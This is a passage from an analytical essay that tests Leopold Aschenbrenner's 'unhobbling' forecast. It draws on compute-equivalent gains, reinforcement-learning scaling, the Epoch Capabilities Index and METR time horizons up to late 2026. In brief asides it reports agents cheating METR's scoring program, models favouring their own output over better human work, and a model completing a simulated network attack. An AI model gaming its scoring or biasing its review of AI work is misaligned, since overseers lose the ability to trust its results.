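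He started with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer, using a second model trained to predict those preferences. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, human raters preferred a small model with this training to one over 100 times larger without it.

In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Aschenbrenner estimated that this was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems. Scaffolding is software that organises the model's work, for example by having one copy plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them. GPT-3.5 with scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% and the coding agent Devin solved 14%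 to 23%.

The list also includes tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and a longer context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 32,000 at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a million. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang from a dictionary and a grammar in its context. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet.

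The best evidence on the list comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because it held the base model fixed, so none of the gain came from a larger pretraining run. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks, which require a model to act over several steps. With the post-training it had at release, GPT-4 completed 20%, and with better post-training, tools and scaffolding it completed nearly 40%. A forecaster who wants to compare this roughly eightfold rise in score with growth in compute needs a way to convert one into the other, because the same multiple in each does not represent the same amount of progress.

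### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed such a conversion, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
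3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach that second level.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google, for example, trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, both on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training them took about 2.9×10^23 and 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a ratio of roughly 9. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, chain of thought improved the smaller model's score more than switching to the larger model did, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 9 or higher. Chain of thought needs no extra training, but each answer takes up to ten times as much compute because the model writes more.

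Sometimes no larger model performs about as well as the improved one, so the researchers have to interpolate. One technique, in which people checked each step of a model's reasoning, raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times more pretraining compute raised the same score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the technique is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

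Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves. They calculated these gains from results in other papers, including the following:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model that uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
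| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, the scaffolding with which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80× |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on human preference, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey produced gains of more than 5 times, and many produced more than 20 times, usually for less than 1% of the pretraining cost. Aschenbrenner summarised the typical range as 5 to 30 times, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. The upper end equals three years of growth in training compute at his trend rate.

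The figures are rough, and several are probably too high. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, which made it easy to outperform. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, they found much smaller gains. A figure can also be large because extra pretraining barely helps on a particular test, which makes almost anything that does help look enormous. On the MATH benchmark, the estimate for one combination of cleaner maths data and majority voting among answers was 1,200,000, and the researchers concluded that their formula didn't describe this case well.

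Like efficiency gains in pretraining, these gains depend on scale, so Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). An improved method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. Chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones, and the smallest versions of Toolformer barely learned to use tools. A multiplier measured on a 2022 model may therefore not apply to one from 2026.

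### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come from three changes that would turn a chatbot into something like a colleague.

Onboarding would give the model the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month. He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not read the company's documents, messages or code. A very long context might fix this. Computer use would let the model work like an office employee, joining video calls, writing emails and operating ordinary software. He considered this the most straightforward of the changes.

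Long thinking would let the model work on one problem for the equivalent of months. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, and translated longer chains into human time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week:

| Tokens used on a problem | Equivalent human effort | Increase over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | |
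| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

To work out what 4 OOMs of extra thinking might be worth, he borrowed a ratio from a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm with which a program learns by playing against itself. The program can also search through possible continuations before each move, and a larger search uses more compute. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search. Since log₁₀(15) is about 1.2, one OOM of training is worth 1.2 OOMs of thinking, and

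4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3

Aschenbrenner rounded this to 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, which he compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The guess about the speed of human thought affects only the middle column of the table, not this calculation.

The ratio has held up well for language models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models at one level of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those with ten times more training compute needed 111,300. This factor of 14 is almost the same as in Hex, but it comes from one score on one benchmark. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a broader range, with one OOM of thinking often worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. At those rates, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth 2 to 4 OOMs of pretraining.

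The length of the extrapolation is a bigger problem. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, only 2.7 OOMs, and a given program's strength levelled off as the search grew. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* likewise found that developers can exchange training and inference compute efficiently only within a limited span. When they did so by changing how they divided training compute between a larger model and more data, the span was 1.2 OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner's calculation holds only if the exchange continues at about the same rate for 3 OOMs.

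### Objections to counting unhobbling

Aschenbrenner conceded that it is hard to put unhobbling on the same scale as compute and algorithms, and he left it out of his graph of effective compute. Toolformer's gain, for example, was over 20 on factual questions and nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so no single number describes it. For many agents the gain can't be calculated at all, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code at any size, so there is no C′ to divide by C. Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate gains for several agents for this reason.

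Some of the essay's critics added in 2024 that unhobbling makes the comparison with schoolchildren very hard to disprove. If GPT-4 fails at something a bright high-school student can do, defenders of the comparison can say that the model has the ability but is hobbled. This objection is fair, but it is weaker against the prediction about coworkers, because Aschenbrenner listed the missing abilities in advance and said models would have them by 2027.

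A forecaster might also mistake a single improvement for a trend. A developer can teach a model to reason step by step only once, and later models start from there. Davidson and colleagues suspected that majority voting and picking the best of many answers were also "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They also expected diminishing returns from using several techniques on the same task. Multiplying five 10-fold gains would give a 100,000-fold gain, but they thought the true combined gain would be much lower. However, they found several cases in which researchers had improved on an earlier technique, as with the human-checked reasoning steps, and they expected larger models to make new techniques possible.

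The most serious objection was that there might be little hidden ability to release. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay written partly in response to Aschenbrenner, pointed out that language models did badly at rearranging coloured blocks, scheduling meetings and solving abstract visual puzzles. When researchers disguised the block problems by replacing the ordinary words, even the largest models scored close to zero. That result would make sense if the models were imitating examples from their training text and couldn't reason about new situations. In that case scaffolding might not help much, and early agents such as AutoGPT had disappointed people who expected it to make them useful.

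The essay attributed a more optimistic explanation to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95^15). It would look incapable of planning when it was only unreliable, and reliability improves with scale. Some of the evidence was also weak. The disguised problems used phrases so strange that people would have struggled with them too, and a reader found that some of the meeting and travel problems were impossible to solve as written. The essay gave a 65% chance, "with high uncertainty", that the current approach with scaffolding and tools would eventually produce original AI research.

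### What happened when models learned to reason

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, and its scores rose steadily as it thought for longer. Aschenbrenner had been vague about how a model would stay on track over thousands of tokens, writing only that "perhaps a small amount of RL" would teach it to plan and correct its mistakes. This was the least supported step in his argument, but it turned out to be right. An early version, o1-preview, also did much better on the block problems, including the disguised ones. An update to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says this result should make people significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason in general.

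Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and several accelerating curves, to the earlier data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The three measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

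This is good evidence against the view that unhobbling produces only one-time jumps, which would have left the slope unchanged. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. Developers also began letting models think for longer in the same months, and several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

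Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, so it is closer to AI research than a maths test is. But the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had just a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

### How much came from thinking longer

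A reasoning model has had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, and it writes much more before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate the effects of these two changes.

Ord, of Oxford University, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which was probably the model it was developed from. The reasoning model was somewhat better when both used the same number of tokens, but most of its advantage appeared only when it used about 30 times as many. This suggests that the training mainly made longer thinking useful.

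OpenAI's charts for o1 allow a more general comparison. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the gain from thinking would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. As a check, Ord looked at a later chart covering the training of o1 and o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as that compute grew 10,000-fold. The o3 model had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third of the tokens for the same score, which fits the same relationship.

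This would make reinforcement learning a very inefficient use of compute, but it was cheap at first because developers began with so little. The table shows what happens if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
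| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimated that each step gives about the same benefit as letting the model think three times as long. The early steps add almost nothing to the total cost of training, but the later ones multiply it. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind and expected perhaps one or two more improvements from this source before it became too expensive. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

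If Ord is right, the steeper trend that Epoch AI found may be temporary, because it covers the years when reinforcement learning was growing from almost nothing. A forecaster who extends the steeper line to 2028 assumes that developers will find something to replace those easy gains.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the observation interesting but warns against strong conclusions. The slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and such trends often depend on details. Ord has since found a version of the o1 chart that shows the relative amounts of compute, and they agree with the estimate, but there are still only a few points. Comparing o1 with o3 also attributes to compute any gains from changes OpenAI made to its training methods in between. Reinforcement learning compute alone may therefore contribute even less than Ord calculated,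 and better methods may contribute more.

Anthropic's compute disclosure suggests that methods matter a lot. The company can't have multiplied its reinforcement learning compute by anything like a million while keeping most of its 2026 models under 10^26 FLOP. It found better ways to train, let its models think for longer, or both, and the disclosure doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The cost of longer thinking

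A developer pays to train a model once but pays for its thinking every time somebody uses it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model and $200 million a year on running it. Adding reinforcement learning equal to 1% of the training budget costs $1 million. If the model then writes 30 times as much for every answer, producing the same number of answers costs $6 billion a year.

Forecasts of automated research assume very large numbers of AI copies. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that a company can run fewer copies at once if each needs more compute, and that the first human-level systems may be very expensive to use. A data centre that could run 30 million copies of a fast-answering model could run only a million copies of one that thinks 30 times as long. Each of the slower copies would be more capable, so together they might still be worth more, but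 a forecaster shouldn't combine the slow model's abilities with the fast model's number of copies.

The cost per token falls over time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By these figures, a given amount of hardware supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At that rate, offsetting a 30-fold increase in thinking would take nearly six years.

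### Long work, memory and computer use in late 2026

Models can now spend millions of tokens on one problem, as Aschenbrenner predicted. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much they gain from it. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly:

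| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Increase | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
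| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The software results are weak evidence about the value of long thinking, because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is better evidence, because nearly 3 OOMs of extra tokens brought almost no improvement. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed exchange rate between thinking and training. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, because the test had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. But the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones, which suggests that developers are still extending how long a model can usefully work.

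These budgets count the text a model reads as well as what it writes, so 10 million tokens here is much less thinking than in Aschenbrenner's table. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, but only 9 when it didn't. A researcher working on an open problem has no such feedback. On the medical questions, models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

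The study's clearest example of long independent work is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The institute allowed 100 million tokens for it. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. In software, the leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks are much longer than the short exchanges of 2024, but shorter than the weeks of independent work that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027.

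Memory has improved mainly through workarounds. McFadyen and colleagues used one called compaction. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. Developers also build assistants that save notes and reread them in later conversations. Both methods extend what a model can keep track of, but neither changes its parameters. Aschenbrenner had noted that people turn what they read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to absorb what they learn in context. An employee's first month consists largely of this kind of learning, so onboarding is the part of the prediction with the least evidence.

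Computer use arrived early. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer from screenshots, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. AI research depends less on this ability than most office work does, because researchers can write code, start experiments and read results through text commands. The models in the institute's software tests had only a command line and Python. Automated AI research could therefore arrive before a model can do every job people do at a screen.

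## Turning the totals into predictions of ability

Aschenbrenner expected larger training runs to contribute 2 to 3 OOMs of effective compute in the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, and better algorithms 1 to 3, for a total of 3 to 6. His best guess was "perhaps" 5. He counted unhobbling as a further gain but did not quantify it.

His best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than the sum of its parts. His preferred figures were about 2 OOMs each for compute and algorithms, which add up to 4, and his trend of one OOM a year also gives 4. Reaching 5 requires either the third OOM of compute, which he called plausible, or unusually fast algorithmic progress. But he did mean 5, because he also wrote of a 100,000-fold increase and calculated that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute, which is about 130,000 times faster.

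The extra OOM matters because the forecast is based on a comparison with the previous jump. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and Aschenbrenner attributed another 1 to 2 OOMs to algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. A gain of 5 OOMs would match that jump, 4 would fall somewhat short, and 3, the bottom of his forecast range, would be half to two-thirds of it.

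### A recount at the end of 2026

By mid-2025 the largest training runs were spread widely around the trend, which implied about 2.6×10^26 FLOP for a leading model released that May. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs above the trend and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of an OOM below it. If Nesov's later guess of 7×10^25 FLOP for the Opus 4 models is closer, the shortfall was nearly 0.6 OOMs. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the 300,000 or so that the trend implied. Spending kept up with the trend, which implied roughly $300 billion. Reuters put the 2025 investment plans of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft at about $320 billion.

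In December 2026, three and three-quarter years after GPT-4's release, a forecaster can redo the calculation with better figures. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, an upper bound that is 2.5 to 12.5 times the compute in Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4. The sixfold yearly algorithmic gain from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper compounds to about 830-fold over the same period.

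| Source of growth since GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's trend, in OOMs | Recount, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total | 3.75 | 3.3 to 4.0 |

The totals agree well, but their makeup is very different. Aschenbrenner attributed half of the growth to compute, while in the recount, compute accounts for between an eighth and just over a quarter.

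The agreement is partly luck. The ceiling of 10^26 FLOP applies to most of one developer's models, and Nesov's estimate of 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0 would add half an OOM. The efficiency figure is much less certain. Algorithms contribute 2.3 OOMs at the fourfold yearly gain that LLaMA 2 implies and 4.9 at the twentyfold gain that LLaMA 3.1 implies. The sixfold figure probably also includes some post-training gains. The older rate of 0.45 OOMs a year excludes them and lowers the total to between 2.1 and 2.8.

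The recount also can't show that more effective compute leads to more ability. Ho and colleagues inferred algorithmic efficiency from improvements in benchmark scores, so using it to predict such improvements would be circular. Aschenbrenner's estimate mostly avoids this problem because it came from text prediction and image recognition, but predicting text with less error is very different from doing somebody's job.

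### From orders of magnitude to a job description

Aschenbrenner gave two kinds of evidence that effective compute can be used to predict ability. First, performance on particular tests follows smooth curves. OpenAI found that GPT-4's success on coding problems fitted a regular trend across 6 OOMs of compute, as long as it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate. Second, people who expected slower progress had been wrong. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the MATH competition problems in 2021, and the researchers who built the benchmark thought that scaling alone would be an impractical way to do well on it. That August, professional forecasters estimated a range for the top score by June 2022, but the best model by then solved half the problems, which was above their range. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams before 2029, and GPT-4 got one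 within months.

These examples are good reasons to distrust confident predictions that progress will hit a wall, but they are weaker evidence of how much ability each OOM adds. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50% on MATH, took a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem, so unhobbling accounted for some of the jump. A smooth curve for coding problems lets a developer predict the next score on coding problems, but somebody still has to decide which score corresponds to the ability of an AI researcher.

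Aschenbrenner turned the totals into predictions of ability by comparing models to schoolchildren. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story about unicorns, which would have been impressive for a preschooler. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic and write basic poetry, like an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams. He said models were developing at about three times the speed of a child. On this comparison, they went from the level of a four-year-old to that of a 17-year-old in four years, and another four years at the same rate would bring them to the level of a 30-year-old with a doctorate and a career.

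The comparison hides how uneven the models' abilities are. A child who can pass a calculus exam can nearly always also keep track of a week's homework, notice when a plan has gone wrong and ask for help. These abilities develop together in people, so teachers can infer a lot from an exam, but they don't develop together in language models. GPT-2 wrote more fluently than any preschooler but had trouble counting to five. GPT-4 passed the exams but could not work on a task unsupervised for an afternoon. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the unevenness and attributed most of it to hobbling, but research depends largely on abilities that exams don't test.

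It also treats the distances between stages as equal. The data don't imply that because 5 OOMs covered the distance from preschool to high school, another 5 will cover the distance from high school to an expert researcher. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes this objection to every measure of AI progress. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, whereas one more point on a benchmark can represent a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but statements such as "progress is accelerating" or "this was a small step" need units of constant size, which Lewis argues no measure of AI ability has.

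The problem affects sceptics too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4 had brought no very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought models might handle eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but they did not. These results count against the idea that a bigger run by itself produces a new kind of model. However, Greenblatt included GPT-5 among the bigger runs, and according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-5 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. Whether the progress of those years counts as a "large jump" also depends on the scale used to plot it.

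### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the S-shaped curve from the *Rosetta Stone* paper to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Unlike any single test, it can compare models that have no useful test in common.

Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and every benchmark has a steepness of 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's capability is also 0. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on a new one. The S-shaped curve reaches 88% at 2 units above the difficulty and 12% at 2 units below it, so B's capability is 2 and the new benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so C's capability is 4. A would score close to zero on the new benchmark and C close to 100% on the old one, so neither test alone could have measured the distance between them, but B's scores on both tests link the two models. With hundreds of models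 and dozens of benchmarks, there are many such links, and an odd result on one test has little influence.

In the statistical model, each extra unit of capability multiplies an AI model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever it starts. That partly answers Lewis, but multiplying the odds by the same factor need not add the same amount of usefulness. Epoch AI also has to choose the zero point and the size of the unit on the published scale, so a score of 160 is not twice as good as one of 80.

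Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon after. The previous record was 169. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. If the trend continues, the best model will score about 190 at the end of 2027. Nobody knows what a model with that score will be able to do, and the index doesn't specify a score at which a model could do an AI researcher's work.

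### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses difficulty in a unit people understand, the time a skilled person needs for the task. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

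METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Then an AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

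METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capabilities index. The two yardsticks are close relatives. The index infers difficulty from the scores themselves, whereas METR measures it with a stopwatch. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. For a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives:

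| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 hours | 12% |

The same model would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant for anyone who needs reliable work, and it can be several times shorter than the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Language models' abilities are uneven even within this narrow set of technical tasks, so the horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results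 on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. They found that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with a best horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Those two horizons imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but a trend fitted to many models need not pass through either, and METR had changed the tasks in between.

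Changing the tasks makes a visible difference. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling times moved with it:

| Period | Doubling time on the old tasks | On the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

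Part of the apparent speed-up came from revised estimates. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. But recent progress is well above the long-run rate on both task sets, so progress accelerated even without the revision.

The horizon also allows a rough test of Aschenbrenner's exchange rate. If the horizon doubled every seven months over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it grew about 115-fold. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs over the same period, so each OOM would have multiplied the horizon by two to three. Since GPT-4, the horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes to 27 hours, a factor of about 460. Spread over the 3.3 to 4.0 OOMs in the recount, that is about a fivefold increase per OOM. The periods and task sets don't match perfectly, and the efficiency figures are shaky, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable. But a forecast made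 in 2023 with a fixed exchange rate would have predicted much too short a horizon. Unhobbling is the most obvious candidate for the cause, since training a model to reason and act over many steps should help most on long tasks.

### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of growth.

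Some of the errors have a known direction. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that half of the people fail looks shorter than it really is. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert, because the contractors lack the background knowledge of someone doing the same task in their own job. One possible bias would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the models' progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

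Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In the January 2026 set, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. The best models soon completed most of the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable, and responded with the harder tasks of November.

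Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but decided by March that this was much too conservative. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction. The tasks are different, so this doesn't fully confirm the prediction, but a forecaster should be slow to discard a trend because of one model with an interval that wide.

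The most damaging criticism is that benchmark horizons are much longer than the horizons AI achieves in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon that benchmarks implied for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models at the start of September 2026, Naam calculated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

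Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure, an 80% horizon, from ECI scores rather than from a METR measurement. METR's own best result two months later was 27 hours at 50% success. With the slope in the example above, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 10 hours, still some 50 times the OpenAI figure.

Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts the measured horizon in the same example by another factor of 2.6. This leaves a gap of about 20-fold. The slope is only an illustration, and a flatter curve would explain more of the gap. METR's own results suggest an obvious explanation for the rest. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge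 the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

### Tests closer to research

METR's November update compared models with skilled people on tasks that resemble parts of AI research. In an optimisation task, the aim is to improve a number, such as a program's speed, so a computer can rank the human's solution against the model's. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the people they tested on coding and optimisation. Much of an AI company's engineering is optimisation of this kind, including making training runs faster, and the finding is the best evidence for the "engineer" half of Aschenbrenner's "AI researcher or engineer".

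In the same update, results on tasks that needed judgement were less favourable to the forecast. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, quotes no explanation from METR, but the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that the shortfall on open-ended tasks was not surprising. METR did find that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

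In a similar test for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. This 17-point gap is a good measure of how much an average over benchmarks can miss.

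The models failed in the ways a weak junior researcher would. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI to check AI. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. An organisation that grades against its own house style may also mark down work that another employer would accept. And 82% is close enough to the standard that the next generation of models could plausibly meet it on some tasks.

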